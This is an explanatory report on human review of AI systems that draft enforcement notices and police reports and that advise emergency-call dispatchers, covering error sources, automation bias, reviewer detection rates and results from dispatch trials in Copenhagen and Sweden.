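# Human oversight of AI agents that draft penalty notices and prioritise emergency calls

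## The two kinds of work and the place of the human reviewer

Human oversight of AI in public services means that a person checks what an AI system produces and can change or stop it. Police forces and other enforcement bodies are trying out AI on the paperwork for fines and prosecutions. Emergency control rooms are trying it out on triage, which means sorting calls by urgency and choosing a response to each. In both jobs, agencies usually keep a reviewer between the AI and the public, and in some places the law requires one. The reviewer is an officer, dispatcher or clerk who must check or approve the output. Whether that approval is a real check depends partly on how long the reviewer has, what the screen shows and how often the AI is wrong.

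In the first of two invented cases, a traffic officer opens a queue of draft notices, which are penalty notices that an AI has filled in but nobody has issued. The top one concerns a car in a bus lane. The software has read the number plate, looked up the keeper's address, picked the offence and written the text, but it has mistaken a B for an 8. The officer can enlarge the photograph and see the mistake, or press "approve" and go on to the next notice. This decision is the approval step, and nothing reaches the driver until the officer makes it.

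A man calls for an ambulance and says his wife has collapsed and is "breathing funny". Software monitoring the call shows the dispatcher a suggested priority in the middle of the scale, but gasping of that kind can be a sign that the heart has stopped. The dispatcher has to accept or overrule the suggestion while still talking to the husband.

### What the AI does, and where the person stands

An agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of a task itself, such as gathering records, filling in a form and placing it in a queue. Computer Weekly's report on Singapore's guidance for organisations that deploy agents gives the examples of updating a customer database and processing a payment without a person directly intervening. The bus-lane software fits the definition, but the emergency-line software does not, because it only listens and offers one suggestion. Suppliers and officials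 use the word "agent" loosely, so it helps to ask which of four things a product does.

Filtering decides which cases a person will see. The Singapore Police Force's *From Frontlines to Frontiers* (2026) describes TRACER, a video tool that picks out traffic violations in footage from the public and marks when each one occurs. Drafting produces a document. The same force has a generator that condenses evidence and findings into a summary of facts. Recommending proposes a judgement, such as a priority for a call, and leaves the decision to somebody else. Acting changes something outside the software. Khaleej Times' *Dubai Police drones can reach emergency scenes before patrols* (2026) reports that Dubai Police have a system that can automatically send a drone to an incident when no street camera covers the spot.

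Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, similarly distinguish between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. They define a system's authority as separate sets of rights over data, inferences, tools and actions, so a system can be allowed to write a notice without being allowed to send it. In a control room, software can easily cross from recommendation to action by accident, for example by sorting the waiting calls by its own suggested priority while the dispatcher is busy.

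A reviewer's chance of finding a mistake also differs across the four functions. An officer can reread a draft, and a dispatcher can disagree with a recommendation. But no one sees a case that the filter dropped, and an action may be complete before anyone checks it.

A person can oversee the system in three ways. They can approve each case before it takes effect, which engineers call "human-in-the-loop". They can watch the system run and intervene when they see trouble. Or they can review overall results afterwards, using logs, samples and error rates, and correct the system more than individual cases.

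The Singapore Police Force sets human oversight of its drones and patrol robots according to how mature the technology is. One operator may oversee several of the more mature systems at once, while officers keep the critical decisions for newer ones. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) bases oversight on the stakes. It wants human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of the oversight itself. For emergency work, the stakes look like the better guide, because a call-sorting tool that has run for years without trouble may still put a cardiac arrest in the wrong queue.

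The United Arab Emirates offers an example of reviewing overall results. According to the minister Omar Al Olama in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, every AI agent in the federal government will have to connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions, with continuous auditing by people and other AI systems. Such an audit could reveal that one camera keeps misreading one type of number plate, which an officer checking single notices would probably miss. But it comes too late for drivers who have already been sent incorrect notices, so agencies often combine the positions.

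### How the two jobs differ

The most obvious difference is how much time the reviewer has. An officer can leave a draft notice until the afternoon, if the legal deadline for serving it allows, and can go back to the footage or ask a colleague. A dispatcher has perhaps a minute and must rely on what one frightened witness says.

The harm also falls on different people. A wrong fine hurts the person named on it. Giving an emergency call too low a priority (under-triage) can hurt the patient, who may not be the caller, while giving it too high a priority (over-triage) can hurt someone elsewhere in the city by tying up their nearest ambulance.

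A wrong fine is easier to put right than a missed cardiac arrest, which usually can't be undone, because the agency can cancel the fine and return the money. But a notice may carry more than a fine. Singapore suspends drivers who collect too many demerit points, and Sim (2026), in *Committee of Supply Debate 2026 on “Building a Future-Oriented Home Team”*, told parliament that the government was considering a lower threshold and longer suspensions. A delivery driver who is suspended for a few weeks loses wages, and cancelling the notice afterwards does not restore them. Al Olama calls any agent decision that affects a person's livelihood a "red line", and puts some document renewals among the services where more autonomy is tolerable. By that test, a notice that can lead to a suspension is much closer to an emergency call than to a document renewal.

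The two kinds of work also differ in whether the people affected can object. The driver receives a letter that gives a reason and can contest it, which adds a check after the officer's. This check misses some errors, since some people will pay a wrong fine to be rid of it. The caller generally does not know what priority the call received and can do little except ring again. Someone who waited longer because another call was over-triaged will never find out. The dispatcher is therefore often the last person able to catch the mistake, and has the least time to do so.

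### Counting the errors

Two measures describe how well a filter or an alert works. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of other cases that it leaves unflagged. Suppose a control room takes 100,000 calls, of which 1,000 are cardiac arrests, and its software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The software flags 900 of the arrests and misses 100. It also flags 5% of the other 99,000 calls, producing 4,950 false alerts. Engineers can set the software to raise alerts more readily, in which case it will miss fewer arrests but raise more false alerts.

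Which of these errors reaches a reviewer depends on the job. In traffic enforcement, the harmful error is flagging a lawful driver (a failure of specificity), and the officer can reject the resulting draft notice. On the emergency line, the worst error is failing to flag a cardiac arrest (a failure of sensitivity), and the dispatcher sees no alert. Requiring a person to approve every alert would therefore not help those 100 patients, who depend on a dispatcher listening to the call independently of the software.

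For errors that do reach a reviewer, a short formula gives the number that get through:

wrong outcomes approved = number of drafts × AI error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The detection rate is the share of the AI's errors that reviewers catch before approval. If the AI drafts 100,000 notices and 2% are wrong, there are 2,000 wrong drafts. Reviewers who catch 75% of them would approve 500 wrong notices, while reviewers who catch 25% would approve 1,500. An agency that looked only at its AI's accuracy would not see this difference.

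The two rates are probably not independent. People who work with a reliable machine tend to check it less, which is part of what researchers call automation bias. Suppose the supplier improves the software until only 1% of drafts are wrong, and reviewers, who now see half as many errors, relax and catch only 50% of them. The number of wrong notices that get through is then 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 500, the same as before the improvement.

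The formula omits correct drafts that a reviewer wrongly rejects and cases that the filter never passed on. It also gives every error the same weight, which is tolerable for notices that all carry the same fine. For emergency calls, a total of 500 could mean 500 ambulances sent with slightly more urgency than needed or 500 sent too late, so the formula has to count over-triage and under-triage separately.

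### What agencies were using by late 2026

Official announcements run well ahead of daily use, and most of what is in use is simpler than an agent.

Singapore's police have put a chatbot called R-COP into self-help kiosks, where it prompts people for the relevant details as they lodge a report. It began at seven divisional headquarters in October 2025 and had spread to 21 more police centres by April 2026. The Straits Times' *Home Team uses NVIDIA’s latest AI chips to supercharge public safety robots* (2026) lists it among the AI tools already in use, as an aid to drafting police reports. Sim told parliament in February that new traffic cameras, which use video analytics to filter footage for violations and also read number plates, would be fully operational within the first quarter of the year. In May the force was still "exploring" TRACER, which would do similar work on the public's own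 footage. Officers can also draft documents with Teammate, a conversational tool from the government agency HTX. *HTX launches Home Team AI Suite to boost AI adoption* (Yap, 2026) describes turning Teammate into an agent that completes tasks across several systems as a future step. None of these tools, as their makers describe them, takes a penalty notice all the way from evidence to the approval queue.

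The Emirates have the boldest target, to move half of federal services and operations to agentic AI within two years. The government has launched initial agents for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, and has ruled out about 30% of services for now because the consequences of a mistake there would be too serious. The head of the federal ambulance and civil defence authority told Gulf News that "we are transforming our operations to use agentic AI". The projects shown at the authority's forum were a drone for burning buildings, a wrist device that monitors firefighters, and small rovers for collapsed buildings. None of the three drafts penalty notices or prioritises emergency calls. A senior Dubai Civil Defence officer described such projects as proofs of concept that would go through further evaluation and a pilot before real use. Dubai Civil Defence does already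 have AI models that identify high-risk areas and help it distribute resources, according to Emirates 24/7's *Dubai Civil Defence responds to fires in under 4 minutes*.

WAM's *Dubai Police advances Agentic AI plans* (2026) reported that Dubai Police were also still discussing agentic AI in council in October. That month, the head of their command and control section said that AI does not directly intervene in receiving calls and that the force uses it to analyse incident reports at the end of each shift. In Khaleej Times' *'Invisible' AI saves lives in Abu Dhabi* (2026), the chief executive of Presight AI makes a stronger claim, that software in Abu Dhabi already weighs hospital capacity and free operating theatres to support decisions about where an ambulance takes a patient. Presight supplies the system, so this is a vendor's account, and it concerns the ambulance's destination more than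 the call's urgency.

The British government launched PoliceAI, a national centre for testing and spreading AI in policing, in June 2026. According to *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* (2026), the centre has £75 million over three years and will pilot tools for sorting, disclosing and summarising digital evidence in up to ten forces during 2026–27, before all forces receive them in 2027. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026) reported that plans from January also covered producing case files and recording and classifying crimes. These tasks are the closest the programme comes to drafting notices.

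Britain has gone further with telephone calls, though only non-emergency ones. The 101 line takes 20 million calls a year, about a fifth of them meant for other organisations. Fifteen forces have piloted software that matches each call to a list of likely reasons for ringing and redirects matters that are not for the police. The caller hears the system's interpretation of the request and must accept or reject it, so the first reviewer is a member of the public. Doubtful calls go straight to the police, and the 999 emergency line has not changed, according to *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* (2026).

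Some American centres use AI on both emergency and non-emergency lines but give it different powers on each. In Snohomish County, Washington, a virtual assistant called Ava answers non-emergency calls by itself and transfers real emergencies to a dispatcher. It has handled more than 220,000 calls since 2024. On 911 calls, the county is only piloting a companion tool, Cora, which takes notes and offers reference material to the dispatcher, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. The most recent national figure, from Carey (2026) in *Survey*, is that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. This includes centres that have only begun to look at products as well as those, like Snohomish, that already use them.

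## How an agent fills in an enforcement notice, and where errors enter

Software drafts an enforcement notice in seven steps. It takes in the evidence, extracts who, where and when, matches the facts to the elements of an offence (the points an agency has to prove), chooses the legal provision and the amount, writes the narrative, attaches the evidence and puts the draft in a reviewer's queue. Each step uses the output of the one before, so an early mistake can remain in the draft when it reaches the approval step.

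Products already on sale do parts of this. The one from the American company Flash Inspector (2026) comes closest to covering the whole sequence. A fire inspector wears a camera and talks through the visit, and the software drafts a report with references to the fire code. It also works with the department's records system. The company claims that this turns eight hours of documentation into a 15-minute review, but its press release cites no study for the figure.

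Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, has two products for police. Draft One writes a narrative from the audio on an officer's camera, with prompts for details the officer must add, and Form One fills in fields such as names and addresses. Code Four, a small competitor, uses video as well as audio, according to The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025). Mark43 (2026), which sells records software to police, says its Report AI works within agencies' existing systems and data and improves report quality.

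Singapore's TRACER covers the start of the process for traffic offences. Its footage comes from the public, so an officer may have to rely on the picture quality and clock of a stranger's camera. The Singapore Police Force is also developing a Case Recommender, which shows investigators where their findings support or contradict each other and relates them to "relevant frameworks". This is a form of matching facts to rules, though more for criminal investigations than for fines.

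### A notice for a blocked exit

In an invented example, an inspector finds six crates of vegetables against the back exit door of a restaurant and says so aloud for her camera. The manager tells her that the delivery arrived five minutes ago, and two waiters carry the crates away while she watches. On her way out, she mentions to a colleague that the last place they visited had a chain on its exit. The local code, also invented, makes it an offence for the occupier of business premises to obstruct a required exit. The penalty is $500, or $1,000 for a repeat offence, but inspectors should give a warning if the occupier clears the exit at once. The restaurant should therefore get a warning.

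The software begins with 20 minutes of video and the restaurant's file. Several programs process the recording before any writing starts. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast episode, the data scientist Anthony Berghammer describes some of them, including programs that transcribe speech, turn video into images and look for objects in them, and pick out names, vehicles and places. Each can fail separately. In the restaurant, an extractor fan drowns out the manager's explanation, so the transcript is missing the part about the delivery.

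Some facts are missing from the recording. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes a deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, who explained that Draft One can't include what officers see but don't mention.

The software next extracts the name, address, time and door for the draft notice. The city's register still lists the tenant who left last year, so the software names the wrong company as the occupier. The inspector started her commentary at the front of the building, so the software enters "front exit" in the location field.

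Axon's Form One does this kind of work, and police in Lafayette, Indiana, tested it for seven months. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes a Forbes article based on the officers' emails, in which they complained that Form One got names and number plates wrong even when people stated them clearly in the footage. One officer wrote that a simple form that used to take 30 seconds by hand now took three minutes because of the errors. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished tool. The emails don't show how often the errors occurred, but a penalty notice depends on correct names and number plates.

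The software must match a fact to each element of the offence: business premises, an occupier, a required exit and an obstruction. The video shows a door and some crates. Whether the door is a required exit depends on the building's approved plan, which nobody gave the software. A language model can easily write "required exit" anyway, because notices of this type usually contain the phrase.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University saw a real error of this sort in 2025 when producing police reports with three kinds of generative AI. The input for one assault case recorded, without giving a reason, that nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility. The finished report stated that the victim had refused to go, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

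The software then picks the provision and the amount. The previous tenant once received a warning at this address, so the software treats the blocked door as a repeat offence and sets the penalty at $1,000. An agency can prevent invented amounts by having ordinary software, instead of the language model, look up the penalty in a table. The table would still return $1,000 here, because the notice already names the wrong company.

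KnifeHunter, a tool that British police use to identify knives from photographs, has a similar weakness. Its catalogue flags whether each knife could be an offensive weapon in law. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, point out that matching a photograph to the wrong knife would also produce the wrong flag.

The software can add claims to the narrative that nobody made. For example, if the transcript includes the inspector's remark about a chained door at the last place she visited, the draft may say that this restaurant's door was chained.

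Officers at Hertfordshire Constabulary in England logged such additions while testing ADA, a system that drafts witness statements from video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) reproduces several entries. One statement described clear weather and an unobstructed view of the people outside a house, though the witness had mentioned neither. Another put a threat at about 18:00, though the witness had given no time. A court could use such details to judge how far to trust a witness, so the additions made the evidence look stronger than it was. ADA also tended to include every person and place mentioned in the interview, even those unrelated to the offence.

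The software attaches the sharpest picture of the crates against the door, taken before the waiters moved them. The photograph is genuine and supports the draft, but the footage of the waiters stays in the archive. Mustafa and Husain want every statement in an AI's output to link to a time in the recording, so that a reviewer can go straight to it. But they warn that such a link can make a wrong statement look as if somebody has already checked it.

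Finally, the draft enters the queue. If it goes to the inspector who made the visit, she may remember that the chain was somewhere else. A colleague has only the file, and may miss the error because the photograph matches most of the text.

Small error rates at each job add up. If the agent did each of the seven jobs correctly 99% of the time and the errors were independent, about 93.2% of drafts (0.99⁷) would be free of error. Real errors are probably not independent, since one noisy recording can spoil several jobs at once. Fewer drafts would then be wrong, but the wrong ones would contain more mistakes on average.

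The Singapore Civil Defence Force's *Emergency Medical Services, Fire and Enforcement Statistics 2025* (2026) lists 14,750 fire safety enforcement checks, 2,668 fire hazard abatement notices and 1,209 notices of offence in 2025. Nothing in the release suggests that AI drafted any of these notices. An agency that used AI to draft the same number, with 6.8% of them wrong, would produce about 260 wrong drafts a year.

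### The frog in Heber City

In December 2025, an AI-drafted police report in Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). The Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background while the officer's body camera recorded. A police sergeant explained in FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* that the camera software and the report-writing software had both picked up the film.

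A system built the way Berghammer describes can mistake a film's dialogue for part of an incident. The body camera's microphone records the television along with the people at the scene. Speech recognition turns both into text, and a plain transcript doesn't show which lines came from the film. The language model then writes its account of the incident from that transcript. Unless a later program separates the television from the people, the draft includes the film's plot as part of what happened.

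ADA had a milder version of this problem. It picked up background noise until its developers made it focus on one voice at each end of the video call. That works for a conversation between two people, but picking out individual voices would be much harder in a restaurant kitchen.

Details of the frog story vary. The Park Record reported that Heber City's police chief told the city council about a frog in late October, before the department began its own trials. In that account, the report came from police in West Jordan, another Utah city, and the film was "Harry Potter". The Albuquerque Journal's *Police audit includes warning about AI-generated reports* names Draft One as the program responsible, while FOX 13 News mainly discusses Code Four. There may have been two incidents, or one that changed in the retelling, but all the accounts attribute the frog to a film in the background.

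A mention of a frog in a draft police report does little harm, because anyone who reads the draft will notice it. The Federation of American Scientists' memo points out that a different film could have caused a far more dangerous error. If a character in a crime drama had admitted to hiding a knife, the line would have looked plausible in the report.

### What a reviewer can see on the draft

The restaurant notice contains three kinds of error: those a reviewer can see in the draft itself, those that appear only when the reviewer compares the draft with the evidence, and omissions, which leave nothing in the draft to notice.

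| On the draft | What happened | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| "Front exit" in the location field, "rear exit" in the narrative | The crates were at the rear exit | Reading the draft |
| A chain on the door | The inspector was talking about another building | The recording |
| The old tenant as the recipient, with the penalty for a repeat offence | A new company runs the restaurant and has no earlier warning | The current lease or company record |
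| The door as a "required exit" | Nobody checked | The building's approved plan |
| Nothing about the delivery or the waiters | Staff cleared the exit at once | The rest of the recording, or the inspector's memory |

Ordinary software can catch many of the errors visible on the draft, such as blank fields, impossible dates and fields that contradict each other. It has more trouble with the chain, because a chain is a normal thing to find in a notice about a blocked exit. The Federation of American Scientists' memo quotes a warning from prosecutors in King County, Washington, about an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had never been at the scene. Only someone who knew who was there, or who looked it up, could have caught that error.

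A well-organised draft may also look more accurate than it is. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compares AI drafts of disaster situation reports with ones written by professionals. For Cyclone Idai, the AI drafts covered the expected topics about as fully as the professional reports. But across Idai and two hurricanes, exact matching found only 5–11% of the same day's official figures in the AI drafts. A reviewer who checked only that every section was filled in would have missed the problem.

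Reviewers often can't detect an error from the evidence attached to the draft. A reviewer could watch the whole video of the restaurant and not learn that the tenant had changed. To catch that mistake, the reviewer has to know that the source for the company's name may be out of date, and check the name against a second source.

Omissions are even harder to find. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about AI in legal work, argues that the only way to find one is to redo the work, because nothing in a draft points to what is missing. That seems too strong for penalty notices, because an offence has a fixed list of elements and a reviewer can use the list to check the draft for evidence of each one, such as evidence that the door was a required exit.

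Officers who used ADA asked for something similar. ADA did not always identify the "points to prove" in complicated cases, and the officers wanted a later version to show which part of the transcript supported each point. However, a list of points to prove covers only the case against the recipient, so it would leave out the waiters. An agency could add a line for each exception in the code, including the one for an exit that staff clear at once, but a favourable fact that the code doesn't mention could still be missed.

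The fan also drowned out the manager's explanation on the recording. Even a reviewer who replays the entire visit will see the waiters but won't learn that the crates had been there for only five minutes. The inspector can supply that fact if she remembers it. Otherwise, the restaurant will have to supply it after the notice has gone out.

### How often the drafts are wrong

The closest measurements concern police footage and reports, so they are only a rough guide to penalty notices. Mustafa and Husain tested four AI systems on 27 recordings from British police body cameras, 118 minutes in all. The systems listed the events in each recording and transcribed the speech. Depending on the system, the footage did not support 13.6% to 29.5% of the events listed. The systems also did not identify the right type of speaker (an officer, a member of the public or somebody else) for 27.7% to 47.6%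 of utterances.

The best system got only 5.7% of the words wrong, so a transcript can have nearly every word right and still credit an admission to the wrong person. That would matter a great deal if responsibility for the crates depended on what the manager said. Noise made it harder to find and time events. The score for this task, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false events, was 63.1 for the best system overall but 49.7 on three recordings full of shouting or crowd noise.

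These rates are probably higher than a fire inspector would see. Most of the recordings came from news outlets and showed serious incidents, while an inspector's description of a door in a quiet corridor is easier for the software to process. The researchers also counted partly supported events as unsupported. An AI judge did most of the labelling, although it agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 sample events. Even so, the researchers conclude that a person must check every output against the footage before it enters a record.

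The Hertfordshire evaluation gives no overall error rate, but it compares statements that an officer and ADA produced from the same interview. In one example, which the evaluators disguised for publication, the officer dated an assault to Sunday 18 February 2024, while ADA wrote "on a Sunday morning". In a penalty notice, the missing date alone could invalidate the notice. The officer also wrote that the man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand during a 999 call, whereas in ADA's version he took the phone and ended the call. The evaluators do not determine which account is right.

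Invented details became easier to prevent as the Hertfordshire trial went on, although officers said omissions were common. The evaluation covers only the first version of ADA, and by March 2025 the developers had a completely revised version ready for trials. Carnegie Mellon researchers found that error rates differed between AI products and between types of police report. An agency would therefore need to test its own product on each type of notice it issues, because a low error rate on parking fines would be weak evidence of a low rate on fire safety notices.

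*Examining Quality and Bias* (2024), Axon's own test of Draft One, reports that the product's narratives scored better than officers' for terminology and coherence, and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Those five qualities do not include factual accuracy. The City of Boulder, Colorado, whose police use Draft One, tells residents that its narratives can contain mistakes.

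Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, and colleagues gave 92 independent reviewers, all experienced police supervisors, a pool of 80 reports. Officers had drafted 20 of these with the AI tool Draft One, but the supervisors were not told which. They could not distinguish the AI-assisted reports from the conventional ones, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. Adams told the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, that the difference would move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

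Chance would produce a gap that large about 4 times in 100 if the two kinds of report were equally good. The supervisors rated several qualities, so one result at that level is fairly modest evidence. Overall quality did not differ reliably, though the AI-assisted reports did worse on all six separate estimates. The study measured how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers, not how many false statements they contained.

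Human-written reports are a low standard for comparison, since the supervisors approved only about 22% of the reports in either group. That rate is close to earlier estimates of how many reports pass at the first attempt in real departments. A rejected report doesn't necessarily contain a false statement, because a supervisor can also reject it for being unclear or incomplete. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, which is expected because the tool works only from a transcript, but they approved them just as often.

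In a small sample from Hertfordshire, eight statements written by people averaged 8.75 grammatical errors each, while fourteen written by ADA averaged 3.86. The evaluators thought these errors mattered less than they might seem to. The human statements were still easier to read and set events more clearly in context.

AI may keep small details better than people do. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) accepts that AI could in theory reduce accidental omissions, and a Heber City sergeant told The Park Record that Draft One usually gave more detail than he would have written from memory. This is compatible with the complaint from Anchorage, because software that works from sound can keep more of what people said while losing what the officer only saw.

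None of these studies checks human and AI reports of the same incident against the recording, so they cannot show which contain more false statements. Finished reports are hard to use for this comparison because officers edit the drafts. In Las Cruces, New Mexico, when somebody challenged parts of a report as inaccurate, the officer could not recall which sections the AI had written, according to the Albuquerque Journal. Draft One does not keep its original draft, so nobody could check.

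Vendors are better placed to count errors. Axon describes software that sorts users' reasons for rejecting Form One's suggested entries by type of field and type of error, and its staff review the totals to improve the product. A police force could use the same totals to see how often its officers correct a name or number plate, although the totals would leave out any errors the officers missed.

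## AI that listens to emergency calls and advises the dispatcher

A dispatcher has to judge the software's advice during the call, while asking questions and perhaps explaining how to give chest compressions. The most direct evidence on how dispatchers treat such advice comes from a randomised trial of cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019. Seattle has used AI prompts on live calls since December 2023 but has published far less about the results.

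### From speech to an alert

This kind of software transcribes the call while the caller is still talking. A model trained on earlier calls then uses the text to estimate the probability of a particular emergency. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in Copenhagen in which the model made a new estimate every second from everything said so far. If the estimate passed a preset threshold, the software could show a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen.

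Suppose the husband from the earlier example says that his wife has collapsed, and the estimate rises to 15%. It rises to 40% when he says she is "breathing funny", and to 85% when he tells the dispatcher, who has asked how often his wife takes a breath, that it is every ten seconds or so. With a threshold of 30%, the alert appears when he says "breathing funny", but with a threshold of 80% it appears only after he answers the dispatcher's question, by which time the dispatcher has probably recognised the cardiac arrest herself.

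In another invented call, a guest has fainted at a wedding. The caller's first few sentences are much the same, and the estimate reaches 45% before the guest sits up and asks for water. By then the software has raised a false alert if the threshold is 30%, but it never raises one if the threshold is 80%. With a lower threshold, the software therefore detects more cardiac arrests, and detects them sooner, but it also raises more false alerts. Because it makes a new estimate every second, a momentary rise above the threshold is enough to trigger a false alert.

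### What one threshold meant in Copenhagen

Over the 16 months of the trial, the software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned cardiac arrests that a national registry later confirmed. Its sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity 97.4%, which sounds reassuring. But only 17.8% of its alerts were right. This share is the positive predictive value, and it follows from the other figures:

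true alerts = 0.85 × 1,110 ≈ 944

false alerts = (1 − 0.974) × (169,049 − 1,110) ≈ 4,366

positive predictive value = 944 ÷ (944 + 4,366) ≈ 17.8%

Most of the software's alerts were false because cardiac arrests are rare. They made up about 0.7% of the calls, so wrongly flagging 2.6% of the other calls produced far more false alerts than there were arrests. If one call in ten had been an arrest, about 78% of the same software's alerts would have been right. At the real rate, it would have needed a specificity of about 99.4% for half of its alerts to be right.

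The table shows what might have happened to the same calls at other thresholds. Only the middle row uses the software's real sensitivity and specificity.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Arrests missed | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (invented) | 80% | 99% | 222 | 1,679 | 35% |
| As in Copenhagen | 85.0% | 97.4% | 166 | 4,366 | 17.8% |
| Lower (invented) | 90% | 95% | 111 | 8,397 | 11% |

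Each step down the table finds about 55 more arrests. The first step adds roughly 2,700 false alerts and the second about 4,000, so the second step brings more false alerts for each extra arrest found. Where to stop is a judgement that depends on how many ambulances a city can spare, which its ambulance service knows better than the supplier does.

Copenhagen's dispatchers had a sensitivity of 77.5% and a specificity of 99.6%, and when they judged that a patient was in cardiac arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time. They effectively used a higher threshold than the software for identifying an arrest. This accounts for some of the software's advantage in sensitivity, so the figures do not show that it was more accurate overall. A fair comparison would set the software's threshold so that it raised as few false alarms as the dispatchers, then count the arrests each found.

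### The Copenhagen trial

When the software flagged a call as a suspected cardiac arrest, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. In the control group, the system recorded the time of the alert but did not display the alert. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they followed it, they were to send an ambulance and a car with a physician immediately.

Blomberg and colleagues randomised 5,242 calls and analysed 654. Nearly all of the 4,588 calls they excluded were false alerts, and most of the rest were cases such as repeat calls about the same patient or calls where someone had already started resuscitation. Excluding calls after randomisation can bias a trial, but it probably did little harm here because an alert could not change whether the patient's heart had stopped.

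| Outcome | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% | .15 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes | .90 |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% | .47 |

A P value of .15 means that if alerts made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 15 times in 100. The trial therefore found no clear benefit, but it did not rule one out. A rough calculation from the counts gives a range from about 2 percentage points worse with alerts to about 7 points better.

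The researchers had planned the trial around a gap of 10 percentage points because an earlier study had found that difference between the software and the dispatchers. But the control group's recognition rate was 90.5%, so a rise of 10 points was impossible.

### Why the alerts changed so little

Dispatchers in the trial's control group missed only 32 of 336 cardiac arrests, so even if dispatchers had followed every alert, they could not have recognised many more. Dispatchers recognised a much smaller share of all 1,110 arrests, but the trial could include only those that the software had flagged, which were probably the ones that callers described most clearly.

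This ceiling does not explain why the alerts saved so little time. Dispatchers recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when the system hid it. Acting on each alert at once would have saved those 20 seconds. Dispatchers also failed to recognise 22 arrests with the alert on their screen. Ignoring a machine's suggestion when it is right is called under-reliance, and Blomberg and colleagues think more training would have reduced it.

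The dispatchers had good reason to hesitate, because 2,122 of the 2,581 alerts assigned to the group that saw them were false. An alert that is wrong four times in five probably adds little to what a nurse or paramedic can learn by asking one more question. Alert fatigue is probably not the explanation, since the alerts came only about five times a day across the whole control room.

If dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have made 1,519 more urgent ambulance dispatches, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. A city with spare ambulances might accept the extra dispatches. The other 2,764 false alerts were for calls that received the full cardiac arrest response during the trial. This suggests that many of these patients were seriously ill with something else, although some calls may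 have received that response only because of the alert.

Dispatchers in the alert group recognised 93.1% of the cardiac arrests but began resuscitation instructions in only 64.8% of the calls, so even a perfect alert would have left some patients without help from a bystander.

The trial may slightly understate the effect of the alerts, since the same dispatchers worked in both groups and could have learned from the alerts they saw. Breakdowns could also have weakened the effect. The servers were too small for the work, and the software processed only about three-quarters of incoming calls. A dispatcher who saw no alert could not tell whether the software had found nothing, missed a cardiac arrest, withheld its alert for the trial or stopped working.

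These findings describe one program from 2018 at one threshold. Speech recognition and language models have improved greatly since then. A current system might well find more arrests with fewer false alerts, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with one.

### A later trial in Sweden

Dispatchers took much more notice of software in a trial that ran in two Swedish regions from 2021 to 2024. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied moments when an ambulance came free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting for it. Their software calculates a risk score from details such as the patient's age, the answers a nurse has recorded and the nurse's typed notes, and does not monitor the call.

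The dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button to compare them. In a random half of cases, the screen then marked the patient with the highest score. The dispatcher discussed the patients with the nurses who had taken the calls and decided where to send the ambulance. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance was sent to the patient who later proved to have the worst vital signs, or to one of the patients tied for worst.

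Dispatchers were correct in 68.3% of 660 cases with the software's score and 62.5% of 585 cases without it. Choosing at random would have been correct in 55.7%. The score therefore added 5.8 percentage points, nearly as much as the 6.8 points by which dispatchers without it beat chance, which suggests that assessing patients by telephone is hard.

The result is fragile. Its P value was .047, just under the usual limit of .05, and the researchers say that rerunning the random procedure that fills in missing vital signs could move it to either side of that limit. They stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 cases. Dispatchers also knew when they were in the control group, and some seem to have repeated the comparison hoping to get a score.

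The dispatchers seemed to want the advice, and they usually took it. They sent the ambulance to the highest-scoring patient in 80.9% of cases when they could see the score, compared with 54.0% when they could not. Following every suggestion would have raised the share of correct decisions to 72.2%. A colour showed whether the software's confidence in a suggestion was high or low. Dispatchers followed high-confidence and low-confidence suggestions about equally often (81.7% and 80.3%), although the high-confidence ones were correct more often (78.5% compared with 67.4%).

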